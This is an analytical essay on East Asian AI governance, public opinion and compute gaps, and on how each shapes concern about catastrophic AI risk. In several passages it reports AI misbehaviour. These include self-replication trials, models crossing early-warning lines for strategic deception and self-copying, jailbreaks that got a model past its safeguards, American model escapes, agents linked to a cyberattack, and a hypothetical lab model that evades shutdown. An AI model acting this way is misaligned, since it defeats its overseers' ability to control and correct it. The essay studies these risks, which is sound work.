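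Chen mostly proposes administrative measures. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wants a supervision platform to monitor risks, stronger security reviews and specific laws on AI research, development and use. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* reports that he also wants regular guides to help companies and government departments prevent risks. A law on research could close the gap for unreleased models if the legislature passed one and intended it to do more than protect secrets.

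### Chinese scientists and companies

Chinese scientists have warned of extreme AI risks more plainly than their government has. In July 2023 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Since October 2023 he, Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers have met Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that each end in a public statement.

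At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek power without authorisation, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or persistently deceive its makers. The signatories included Xue Lan, who chairs a committee that advises the government on AI governance. Six months later, the first version of the governance framework warned of machines that copy themselves and seek power. The resemblance suggests influence, though the framework could have drawn the same ideas from many other sources.

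Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai then tested one of these red lines. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they gave two downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the tools to operate a computer and told each to make a working copy of itself. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. The trials show that a model could carry out the technical steps when asked, but not that it would try without being asked, break into someone else's servers to do so, or survive once people started looking for it.

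The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory covered more dangers in a 2025 study. It had drawn up a framework with Concordia AI that uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. The laboratory tested models from several countries and found none that crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed those for self-copying or strategic deception. The researchers could not rule out that most models had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Developers have since released far more capable models, so the finding that none crossed a red line is out of date, but the study is still good evidence of which dangers a leading Chinese laboratory considers worth measuring.

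Concordia AI found in its 2025 survey of the field that the number of Chinese technical papers on frontier safety had more than doubled in a year. The starting number was small, and Concordia exists partly to encourage such work. In November 2025 it also launched a platform that publicly rates Chinese and foreign models on the risks of cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, so companies can no longer say that nobody has the tests, though they can ignore the ratings.

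Companies publish less than the scientists would like. In a 2025 article in *Nature*, DeepSeek reported that its R1 model was about as safe as an older OpenAI model, and safer when the company's external filters checked the conversation. Those filters cover DeepSeek's own service, but someone who downloads the model can run it without them.

The US government's AI testing centre reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in making Chinese products look bad, but other testers had also found early DeepSeek models easy to manipulate. The result is consistent with the company's success in the registration process, because the two tests measured different things.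 A model that reliably avoids discussing Tiananmen Square can still be easy to trick into writing malware.

Open models make the difference more serious, because China's registration rules protect people who use a service in mainland China, whereas a criminal in another country may never use that service. Arcesati notes media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some Chinese open models. Beijing could do so because it fears misuse or because it wants to stop valuable technology leaking abroad, and the restriction might look the same in either case.

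### The institutes in Japan and South Korea

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, inside a government agency that promotes information technology. Its guide to evaluating AI, published that September, lists ten things for developers to check, including toxic answers, misinformation, fairness, privacy, resistance to attack and high-risk uses. A separate guide explains how to plan red-teaming, from choosing the attackers to reporting what they find. The institute advises companies and cannot forbid a release, which fits Japan's preference for a law without penalties.

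South Korea followed in November 2024 with an AI safety institute at a state-funded electronics laboratory. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, said that it was not a regulator and would help Korean companies reduce risks that could hurt their competitiveness. A critic could say that this is a service to industry presented as safety work. Supporters could point out that developers are more willing to show an unfinished model to an adviser than to an inspector. The AI Basic Act gives the institute a legal basis, so a future government would find it harder to close.

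Both institutes joined an international network that the United States launched in San Francisco the same month. China is not a member. In 2025 the network tested AI agents in several languages for data leaks, fraud and cyberattack. Sharing this work is useful for governments in the region because safeguards that developers tune in English may fail in Korean or Japanese.

Naver, the company behind the CareCall service for older people, has gone further in its written commitments than either institute. In its safety framework of June 2024, it names two main dangers: loss of control, and misuse such as help with biochemical weapons. Naver promised to reassess its most capable models every three months, or sooner if their capability rose sixfold. One company can therefore be concerned with both older people's loneliness and loss of control over AI, though nobody outside Naver can make it keep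 its promise to reassess its models.

### A dangerous model that stays in the laboratory

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model it doesn't plan to release, and during an internal test the model copies itself to another server and keeps running after engineers try to stop it. The generative AI rules and the companion rules don't apply, because the public can't use the model. An ethics committee might review the project. The governance framework recommends a way to shut such systems down, and the company's own scientists may have signed a statement that calls the behaviour a red line. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents would require a report if the model did enough damage to networks or data. But no binding AI rule sets a level of danger at which the company must stop training.

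California's SB 53 would not ban the model either, but it would require a large developer to tell the state about the risks of using the model internally. The laws therefore differ, but less than one would expect from the difference in public anxiety.

China's government also has powers outside its AI rules. In 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before trading was due to begin. If officials thought a model was about to escape human control, they could probably halt the company's work within hours, and few executives would object. This power is a considerable safeguard against dangers the authorities know about, but it helps much less when they are unaware of a danger, and the exemption for unreleased models makes that more likely.

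People in authority in East Asia do discuss catastrophic risk, so the claim that the region ignores it is wrong in that sense. Xi has spoken about it, regulators have described it in two official frameworks, and Chinese scientists have helped to define the red lines. The voluntary work is more limited but growing, and much of it resembles what American companies do. The claim is most accurate for China's enforceable duties, which are far more specific about virtual romantic partners for teenagers than about models that copy themselves. In South Korea, the claim is wrong even for enforceable duties, because the AI Basic Act sets safety duties for the largest models.

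I think Beijing gives these risks a lower priority but does not ignore them. Its regulators have created tests with pass marks for discrimination and political dissent, but so far not for loss of control.

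## Public opinion, trust in government and room for debate

One possible reason Beijing gives loss of control a low priority is that few Chinese people are asking it to do otherwise. Ipsos (2026), a polling company, found that 83% of its Chinese respondents were excited by products and services that use AI. The American figure was 33%, according to a CNN report relayed by the Bulgarian news site Actualno. The meaning of this 50-point gap depends on what the pollsters asked, whom they reached and how freely those people could answer, though many people take it as proof that the Chinese are at ease with AI and Americans are afraid of it.

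### Exciting products and worrying technology

Ipsos surveys people online in 32 countries and asks about excitement and nervousness separately. The same person can report both, so a high score for excitement doesn't show that people are unafraid. In India, for example, 79% were excited and 63% were nervous.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, though not China. Between January and April 2025, Pew asked 28,333 adults outside the United States whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% of Americans, according to New Space Economy.

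The South Korean results show how much the wording matters. In the Ipsos survey, 74% of South Koreans were excited by AI products. But according to Futurism, no more than 30% of people in any country told Pew that they were more excited than concerned. At least 54% of South Koreans must therefore have felt both equally or given no clear answer. If Pew asked people in China the same question, the result would probably be far below 83% too.

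The public relations firm Edelman polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries in October 2025. In its report *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), 87% of Chinese respondents and 32% of Americans trusted AI. Fewer embraced its growing use (54% of Chinese respondents and 17% of Americans), and the gap between the countries was smaller than for trust but still large, at 37 points rather than 55. Among Americans, 49% rejected the growing use of AI, compared with 10% of Chinese respondents.

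For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries with the accounting firm KPMG, starting in November 2024. More than half were unwilling to trust AI, although 66% used it regularly. People in emerging economies reported more training in AI and a better understanding of it than people in advanced economies. Japan, South Korea and the United States are in the advanced group and China is in the emerging one, so apparent differences between East and West may partly be differences between richer and poorer countries.

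### Where Japan and South Korea stand

South Koreans are much closer to the Chinese than to Americans in their excitement about AI products, and they are among the least worried people in Pew's survey. But their trust in government is closer to the American level. Edelman (2026) surveyed 33,938 people online in 28 countries in October and November 2025, including at least 1,200 in each of the four countries below.

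| | China | South Korea | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust their government to do what is right | 86% | 50% | 37% | 39% |
| Trust companies based in their own country | 90% | 64% | 58% | 60% |
| Think the next generation will be better off | 56% | 23% | 14% | 21% |

Public opinion on AI in Japan differs from that in both China and the United States. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) charts responses to eight statements about AI, covering excitement, nervousness and trust, and finds that Japanese agreement is consistently among the lowest in the world. In Ipsos's 2023 survey, 23% of Japanese respondents said AI products made them nervous, compared with 63% of Americans. About half of Japanese adults told Pew that they had heard a lot about AI, roughly the same share as in Germany and France, so unfamiliarity is not an obvious explanation for the low agreement.

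"East Asian optimism" is therefore a poor summary of these survey results. It describes China well and South Korea with some qualification, but many Japanese people seem neither excited nor alarmed.

### Asking about extinction directly

People can enjoy using AI translation apps and still think AI might end humanity. Pollsters have often asked Americans about this risk. In April 2023, for example, YouGov found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Comparable national surveys from East Asia are scarce.

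For *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Nick Corvino and Boshen Li (2024) surveyed 1,028 Chinese students, 510 at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University. About 78% thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and 85% wanted the government to regulate it. When they ranked possible threats to humanity's survival, AI came last. But people can rank AI below nuclear war and still worry about it a good deal, so this result contradicts YouGov's less sharply than it seems to. Students at elite universities also have better reasons than most people to expect AI to help their careers.

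For an older survey, the 2019 World Risk Poll, interviewers asked people in 142 countries the same question: would intelligent machines mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years? Lisa-Maria Neudert, Aleksi Knuutila and Philip Howard (2020) report in *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* that 47% of North Americans and only 9% of Chinese respondents expected mostly harm. "Harm" could mean anything from lost jobs to extinction. The interviews took place three years before ChatGPT and the public warnings that followed it, so those warnings can't have created the difference, although they may have increased it.

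*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. We can't tell from a worldwide median whether researchers in Beijing and San Francisco agree. Most of the researchers invited did not reply, and those who worry about extinction may have been more willing to answer, perhaps to different degrees in different countries. Comparisons of researchers by country have mostly covered how soon they expect very capable AI to arrive. We therefore know much more about Chinese and American attitudes to AI in general than about how likely people in the two countries think a catastrophe is.

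### How much of the gap could be error

Online surveys can miss people who rarely use the internet. Edelman warns that where internet access is low, its samples are younger, richer and more urban than the population. It cites World Bank figures that put 92% of people in China online, about the same as in the United States. But villagers are less likely to be online than city dwellers, and not everyone who is online joins a survey panel.

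Even if the Ipsos respondents represented only two thirds of Chinese adults, and nobody in the remaining third found AI products exciting, the Chinese figure would fall from 83% to 55%, still well above the American 33%.

Chinese respondents were more positive about AI than Americans of similar age or wealth. Among people aged 18 to 34, 88% in China and 40% in the United States told Edelman that they trusted AI. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 86% and 23%. Because trust in China varied so little with age, a Chinese sample with too many young people would barely change the result. In the richest quarter of respondents, 47% of Americans expected generative AI to leave people like themselves behind, compared with 21% of Chinese respondents.

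People in different countries also use answer scales differently. Edelman asks for a score from one to nine and counts six or more as trust. If a tenth of a country's people choose five where others with the same opinion would choose six, measured trust falls by ten percentage points. Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson (1995) found that Japanese and Chinese students chose the middle of a scale more often than North American students. If that habit is still common, correcting for it would raise Japan's measured trust and widen the gap between China and the United States.

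A tendency to agree with whatever a pollster suggests would have the opposite effect, raising reported excitement, because Ipsos asks people whether they agree that AI products excite them. It would affect Edelman's question much less, since respondents had to choose between a future in which people like them were left behind and one in which they gained a great deal. In the poorest quarter, 65% of Americans and 36% of Chinese respondents chose being left behind, so a tendency to agree can't explain the whole difference between the countries.

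Fear of the authorities is a more serious problem, especially for the 86% who said that they trusted China's government. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) measured it in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* with a list experiment, which works as follows:

- One group sees a few harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them, not which ones.
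- Another group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as support for the Communist Party.
- If the average count is 2.0 in the first group and 2.6 in the second, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has had to reveal their own answer.

When Carter and colleagues asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported the party. In the list experiments, support was between 50% and 70%, and some people may have been cautious even then. Taking the same 20 to 40 points off Edelman's figure for trust in China's government would lower it to between 46% and 66%, which could remove most of the gap with the United States, where the figure is 39%.

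People in China probably conceal less when asked about AI than when asked about the party, because criticizing a chatbot is safer. Even if they concealed just as much, 43 to 63% would be excited about AI products, which is still above the American level. The Chinese figure falls below 33%, to 29%, only if the full 40 points are subtracted and no one outside the panel is assumed to be excited. The difference in excitement is almost certainly real, though its size is uncertain. The difference in trust in government is much less certain.

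### Trust that the state will step in

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CNN that Americans think large companies might escape scrutiny unless insiders speak out, because government oversight is weak. In China, he said, the public trusts the government to intervene if something goes wrong. A business student in Beijing told the same reporters that the government was fully able to manage AI's risks, according to Actualno.

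It is reasonable for people to fear a dangerous AI system less if they expect officials to shut it down within hours, but officials can shut down only the systems they know about.

The polls can't test this explanation well in China. In every country in its five-country AI poll except China, Edelman asked people whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about generative AI, and 24% of Americans did. Edelman says it omits some politically sensitive questions from its annual survey in certain countries so that neither it nor respondents risk breaking local laws. General trust in government is a rough substitute, since people can trust officials to run the railways but not to contain an AI system.

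South Korea offers a better test because people there can criticise their government openly. Edelman's figures imply that 38% of South Koreans trusted their government in late 2024, compared with 41% of Americans. Pew's survey over the next few months, after President Yoon Suk Yeol's failed attempt to impose martial law, still found South Koreans far less worried about AI than Americans. Trust in government can't explain that difference, or why AI products made far fewer people nervous in Japan than in the US, since people in Japan trust their government about as little as Americans do.

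Trusting the government to regulate AI doesn't necessarily make people less nervous about it. In a global survey cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 81% of Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI, compared with an average of 54% across all the countries surveyed. Yet AI products made 58% of Singaporeans nervous, according to Ipsos. Some people may trust a regulator because it takes their fears seriously, in which case a government could raise trust without reducing worry.

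People can also welcome AI in government without trusting officials to control it. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) covers 33 countries, including Japan and South Korea. More than four in ten people surveyed thought AI could help governments improve services or cut costs, but fewer were confident that governments would provide safeguards such as privacy and human oversight.

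Everyday experience with AI may shape public opinion as much as trust does. In a Morgan Stanley survey cited by CNN, 80% of Chinese respondents used AI at least once a week, compared with 54% of Americans. Poe Zhao, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology, told CNN that most Chinese people encounter AI as a cheap product before they encounter it as a subject of debate. American-style arguments about superintelligence may seem remote to someone who mainly uses AI through a free app that marks her son's homework. According to a *New York Times* essay from Shanghai, reprinted by DT Next, the public can understand China's plan to put AI into schools and hospitals more easily than America's pursuit of superintelligence.

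Edelman's data fit this account. In Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States, people who said AI had helped them understand complex ideas were 36 to 45 points more likely to trust it than people who had noticed no effect. But people who already trust AI may use it more and give it more credit for helping. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give useful AI tools to randomly chosen people and see whether their fears changed.

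Americans also worry about much more than extinction. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that most expect AI to worsen online disinformation and the job market, and that they were more likely than people anywhere else to think it would damage their country's economy. Clifford Young and Bernard Mendez of Ipsos connect this pessimism to a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful", although they also think many Americans see a risk to humanity as a whole. People who expect others to get the profits have little reason to accept even a small risk of catastrophe.

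### From private worry to public campaign

Employees of American AI companies have helped turn technical worries into political ones. Jan Leike, who had led an alignment team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The following month, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about dangers. Journalists could report these claims, and campaigners could take them to legislators. California later included whistleblower protections in SB 53.

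American companies have tried to limit this freedom. OpenAI, for example, asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing valuable shares. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. This happened partly because former staff could go to a newspaper and the company feared the publicity.

Such campaigners have a public audience. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of Americans think federal AI regulation will not go far enough, compared with 27% who think it will go too far. Many others were unsure, so a well-publicised resignation could plausibly change minds. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, a few headlines about extinction slightly increased readers' fear of it, which suggests that people worry more when they hear more warnings.

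China leaves less room for the same process. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Harsh criticism of officials often survived. Censors were much more likely to delete posts about events that might bring crowds onto the streets, even when the posts supported the government. Censorship has tightened since then, but the distinction between complaining and organising still helps explain what happens with AI.

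In China, complaints about a particular harm can succeed. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer in Hangzhou, sued a safari park that wanted to scan visitors' faces, and a court ordered the park to delete his data. In 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan complained publicly that Baidu's driverless cars were taking their customers. Founding a national organisation to demand a pause in AI development would be much harder. Most Chinese non-profits must register with the authorities, many need an official sponsor, and the police supervise foreign ones.

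Chinese scientists warn of extreme risks, so the subject is not forbidden. Zhao told CNN that Chinese warnings are quieter and mostly concern loss of operational control, misuse and social disruption rather than extinction. He added that much of the work happens out of public view, through technical standards, security assessments and official filings. This could make Chinese experts look less worried than they are, but it doesn't show how worried they would sound if they could speak freely.

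Japan, South Korea and Taiwan help to show how much one-party rule explains about public activism on AI. Their citizens can found organisations, sue ministries and vote governments out, and they have organised against particular uses of AI. South Korean parents and teachers helped defeat the AI textbooks. Japanese voice actors began a campaign in 2024 against software that copied their voices without permission. Neither campaign was about the risk of human extinction from AI, and none of the three has a movement on that risk as prominent as the American one.

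Taiwan is a partial exception. Audrey Tang signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk while serving as digital minister, whereas no member of the American cabinet signed it. The next year, her ministry invited about 450 citizens to an online deliberation on AI and information. They discussed fraudulent advertisements and deepfakes, but the ministry had chosen the topic, so this is weak evidence of what the participants would have prioritized. Neither Edelman's survey nor Pew's included Taiwan, so it is hard to compare public worry there with worry in South Korea or Japan.

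I think this comparison is strong evidence against censorship as a complete explanation. South Korea has a free press and a public that has repeatedly forced changes of government, yet a smaller share of its people are mainly concerned about AI than in any other country Pew surveyed. If China allowed open debate, its public might come to resemble South Korea's more than America's. Censorship may still have an effect in China, because two countries can be calm for different reasons.

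Restrictions on debate may do more to hide dangers than to change opinions. Even a government that the public trusts to step in cannot act on a danger it does not know about. Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou sees an unreleased model evade an attempt to shut it down. She can tell her manager, an ethics committee or a regulator. If they ignore her and she publishes the evidence, she could lose much more than her job, and few independent organisations could take up her case. An American engineer might lose her job or her shares, but she could still take the evidence to a reporter or a senator.

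## Computing power and beliefs about the speed of progress

Many of the Chinese people who seem unworried about losing control of AI build it for a living. They may be unworried because they have fewer chips and so expect slower progress than their American rivals do. Given their work, good experiences with cheap apps are an unlikely explanation.

According to Chan, the leading American companies concentrate on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and they think progress could soon become too fast for people to control. Chinese companies work on self-improvement too, but Chan argues that they think this point is a long way off because they have less computing power and are advancing more slowly. Chan adds that Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and that they give more attention to supply chains and to spreading AI through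 the economy.

### Why chips would matter so much

Suppose each advance in AI takes a laboratory eight days of human work, such as writing code and interpreting results, and two days of computing. A laboratory with a seventh of the chips needs 14 days for the same computing. Both laboratories then acquire an AI system that does the human work ten times as fast. These figures are illustrative.

| | Many chips | A seventh as many chips |
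|---|---|---|
| Human work | 8 days | 8 days |
| Computing | 2 days | 14 days |
| Total before automation | 10 days | 22 days |
| Total after automation | 2.8 days | 14.8 days |
| Increase in speed | 3.6 times | 1.5 times |

The laboratory with many chips now advances more than three times as fast, and it can use each better model to speed up work on the next. Its staff have good reason to wonder how long they will understand what is going on. Researchers at the other laboratory still wait two weeks for each result. Halving the computing that an experiment needs would have cut the original 22 days to 15, about as much as the AI system did. They therefore have strong reasons to work on efficiency, to look for sources of progress that depend less on chips, and to earn money from the models they already have.

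Real laboratories can run small experiments first and abandon bad ideas early, so a shortage of chips slows them less than the table implies. Chips are also only one influence on what Chinese developers do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the goals they choose to both Beijing's policies and industry constraints. A company might, for example, pursue adoption because AI Plus rewards it.

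### A large gap in chips and a smaller gap in models

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the ratio at about 16 to one. The estimates may differ because one can count chips by location or by owner, and because nobody knows how many reach China illegally. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million chips.

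China's own chips won't close this gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Each chip is much weaker, so Huawei's output would provide less than 4% as much computing power. Huawei is especially short of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data. If it has to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that this capacity will grow by about three quarters by early 2028, which would bring it to roughly 12% of what Colossus 2 has today.

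The models are much closer in capability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's testing centre found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. 80,000 Hours gives a more recent figure of six and a half months.

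Newspapers often report a percentage instead, which can make China look almost level with the US. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives Stanford's estimate of 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3% in October.

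A small percentage gap in Epoch's scores can correspond to many months of progress. DeepSeek's V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released ten days later, scored 152.0, about 5% more. But OpenAI had already beaten V3.2's score with o3 in April, more than seven months before V3.2 came out. Unlike the lag in months, the percentage depends on how Epoch chose to number its scale.

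A model can appear to match its rivals on one task and be well behind on another. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) treated this as a turning point. British and American government testers then found the model "significantly below" the frontier in cyberattack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By late November, the gap looked likely to widen to as much as nine months, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

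Chinese AI companies are closer behind American ones than their supply of chips alone would suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to avoid the wind. They can train their models on the answers of American models (distillation), copy methods that others have already paid to test, and read American researchers' blog posts. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

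Being behind the leading developers also affects how much a company fears AI's dangers. A company half a year behind can see a new danger appear in someone else's model first, so it may reasonably expect some warning even if it thinks progress is very fast.

### When every event is evidence about AGI

In his interview with Thompson, Sheehan says that AGI has always been the "anchor" for how Americans see AI, so they immediately ask whether each safety incident or solved mathematical problem means AGI is close. He says China's leaders see AI as a way to improve many industries and judge new evidence without AGI in mind. His explanation of the difference does not depend on chips. Sheehan adds that the Americans who worry about safety may still be right.

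Suppose an American researcher gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years and a Chinese official gives it 5%. Both learn that AI agents have escaped from a test, and both think such an escape is twice as likely if AGI is near. The researcher should raise her estimate to 67%, and the official should raise his to about 10%. Both have given the news the same weight, but they still disagree about what to do. Sheehan, however, thinks Americans are drawn to the conclusion before they look at the evidence.

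Access to computing power doesn't explain everyone's beliefs about catastrophic risk from AI. Most of the philosophers and donors who made this risk a priority in San Francisco had no AI chips. Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, so owning a large computing cluster can't have given him the idea. Having many chips doesn't reliably make people afraid either. Meta was one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips while its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, ridiculed fears of extinction. Access to chips may do more to explain why people who already take the argument for catastrophic risk seriously think the danger is close.

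### Intelligence that needs a body

Some Chinese scientists expect AGI to take a different form. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a widespread view that human-level intelligence requires physical experience. In this view, a system first learns to handle images, sound and language together. It then develops a "world model", which lets it predict the effects of its actions. Finally, it acts through a robot and learns from the results.

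A robot reaching for a full cup, for example, might predict that the cup will slide towards it. If the cup tips over instead, the system can use the difference between prediction and result to work out what to correct. Over millions of tasks, this becomes a form of self-improvement. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, calls it a "closed loop", and Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that the data people have already produced will never be enough to complete one.

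Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University expects AI to learn in three stages, first from conversation with people, then from acting in virtual worlds, and finally from the physical world. Andrew Yao also considers robots crucial, though he thinks large models will remain the foundation. The companies are more divided. DeepSeek shows no clear interest in robots, Z.ai treats coding agents as central, and ByteDance and Tencent have invested more in world models. Qian is struck by how rarely any of them presents automated coding as sufficient, whereas many people at American laboratories do.

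If these scientists are right, self-improvement will be slower, because a robot needs a few seconds to pick up a cup however clever it is, while software can rewrite itself thousands of times a day. Many robots can practise at once, and Chinese local governments have paid for training centres where hundreds do. Even so, people would have more time to notice a problem and intervene. Slower progress is only partly reassuring, though, because a system that escaped control after learning this way might be able to operate both machinery and computers.

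The embodied view also makes it harder to tell practical aims from ambitious ones. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes developers there who expect AGI to emerge from AI that learns across the whole range of human activity and improves with each use. These developers put AI into factories and clinics to build AGI, but an official who approves the same project may only want to make up for a shrinking workforce.

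Translation makes the ambiguity worse. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean AI with many uses, and translators at CSET chose "general purpose AI" in one text because that was what Chinese writers usually meant. Qian thinks this reading no longer fits the 2026 Five-Year Plan, which lists AGI separately from general-purpose models. But she calls Beijing "AGI-curious". Officials are asked only to "explore" paths to AGI, and the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI.

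### Chinese companies that say they want AGI

DeepSeek's focus on AGI fits badly with the view that Chinese companies care only about useful products. The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (March 2025) reported that the company was putting research ahead of income. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that AGI research would come before commercialisation. A state-backed fund was due to help lead the investment, so at least one part of the government was willing to pay for that priority.

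A supposed transcript of Liang's meeting with investors spread online in July. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* says he discussed a route to AGI and the shortage of computing power compared with the United States. If the transcript is genuine, he was still aiming for AGI despite knowing about the shortage. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes the viral comments only as widely attributed to him. TMTPost had reported his preference for AGI over profit two months before the transcript spread, so the evidence for that preference does not depend on the transcript.

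Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that he was an "outlier" for thinking that Chinese companies are more serious about AGI and self-improvement than most observers believe. He points out that Moonshot also names AGI as a goal and that other companies mention recursive self-improvement when they report their earnings. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) describes AGI-Next, a conference held by Zhipu and Tsinghua University in January 2026, where Zhipu's founder and Moonshot's chief executive spoke. Chinese company leaders may talk about AGI to attract investors and staff, but American leaders have the same reason to do so.

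The actions of the companies and laboratories are better evidence than their slogans. Qian describes a system at the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute said in 2025 that the system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. These are the developers' own claims, and a new design may be no better than an old one. Still, an engineer in San Francisco would recognise both projects as steps towards recursive self-improvement, though neither developer used the term.

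Other specialists see less interest in AGI. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, thinks the Chinese AI community pays less attention to AGI timelines and more to practical uses, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* that China's strategy favours long-term development while American companies pursue superintelligence. These judgements are compatible with Chorzempa's if a few companies are ambitious about AGI and most of the industry, like the government, has other priorities.

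Chorzempa also suggests why a company could expect AGI without worrying much about it. He says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and believe they can build on American work on security and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). A method developed for Claude might well work on a Chinese model if Anthropic publishes it, but it would be of little help if the first serious failure happened at a Chinese laboratory.

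### Did concern rise as Chinese models improved?

If a chip shortage keeps Chinese concern low by slowing progress, that concern should rise as Chinese models approach the frontier, and broadly it has. In 2025 regulators strengthened their voluntary framework's passages on loss of control, and Chinese researchers published more on frontier safety. Xi spoke of loss of control in July 2026. Chan reports that a senior official at the internet regulator later warned of "extreme loss of control".

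But Chinese models in 2026 were not clearly fewer months behind the frontier than they had been on average since 2023. If concern depended on that gap, it should have stayed about the same. Concern could have risen because AI everywhere had become more capable, since a Chinese model six months behind the frontier in 2026 could do far more than one six months behind in 2023. That would still fit the view that people worry more when powerful systems seem near.

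American incidents are another possible cause. The official who warned of extreme loss of control cited the escapes of American models. Chinese officials also worried about Anthropic's Mythos and about an experimental American tool that could quickly take over accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users. None of these events depended on progress by Chinese companies.

Xi's speech is harder to explain this way. He gave it on 17 July, three days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face attack, according to the company's technical report. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 the day before the speech, but officials would have drafted most of the speech earlier. Neither event can be the main reason for what he said, though Chinese companies' steady improvement over the previous year might be.

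The prediction is less accurate for the companies, where it should be most accurate. Chan notes that the founders of Chinese AI companies don't warn that superhuman AI could end humanity, even though their models are only about half a year behind those of Americans who do. The followers Chorzempa describes wouldn't give this warning, but neither would executives who thought it might annoy the government.

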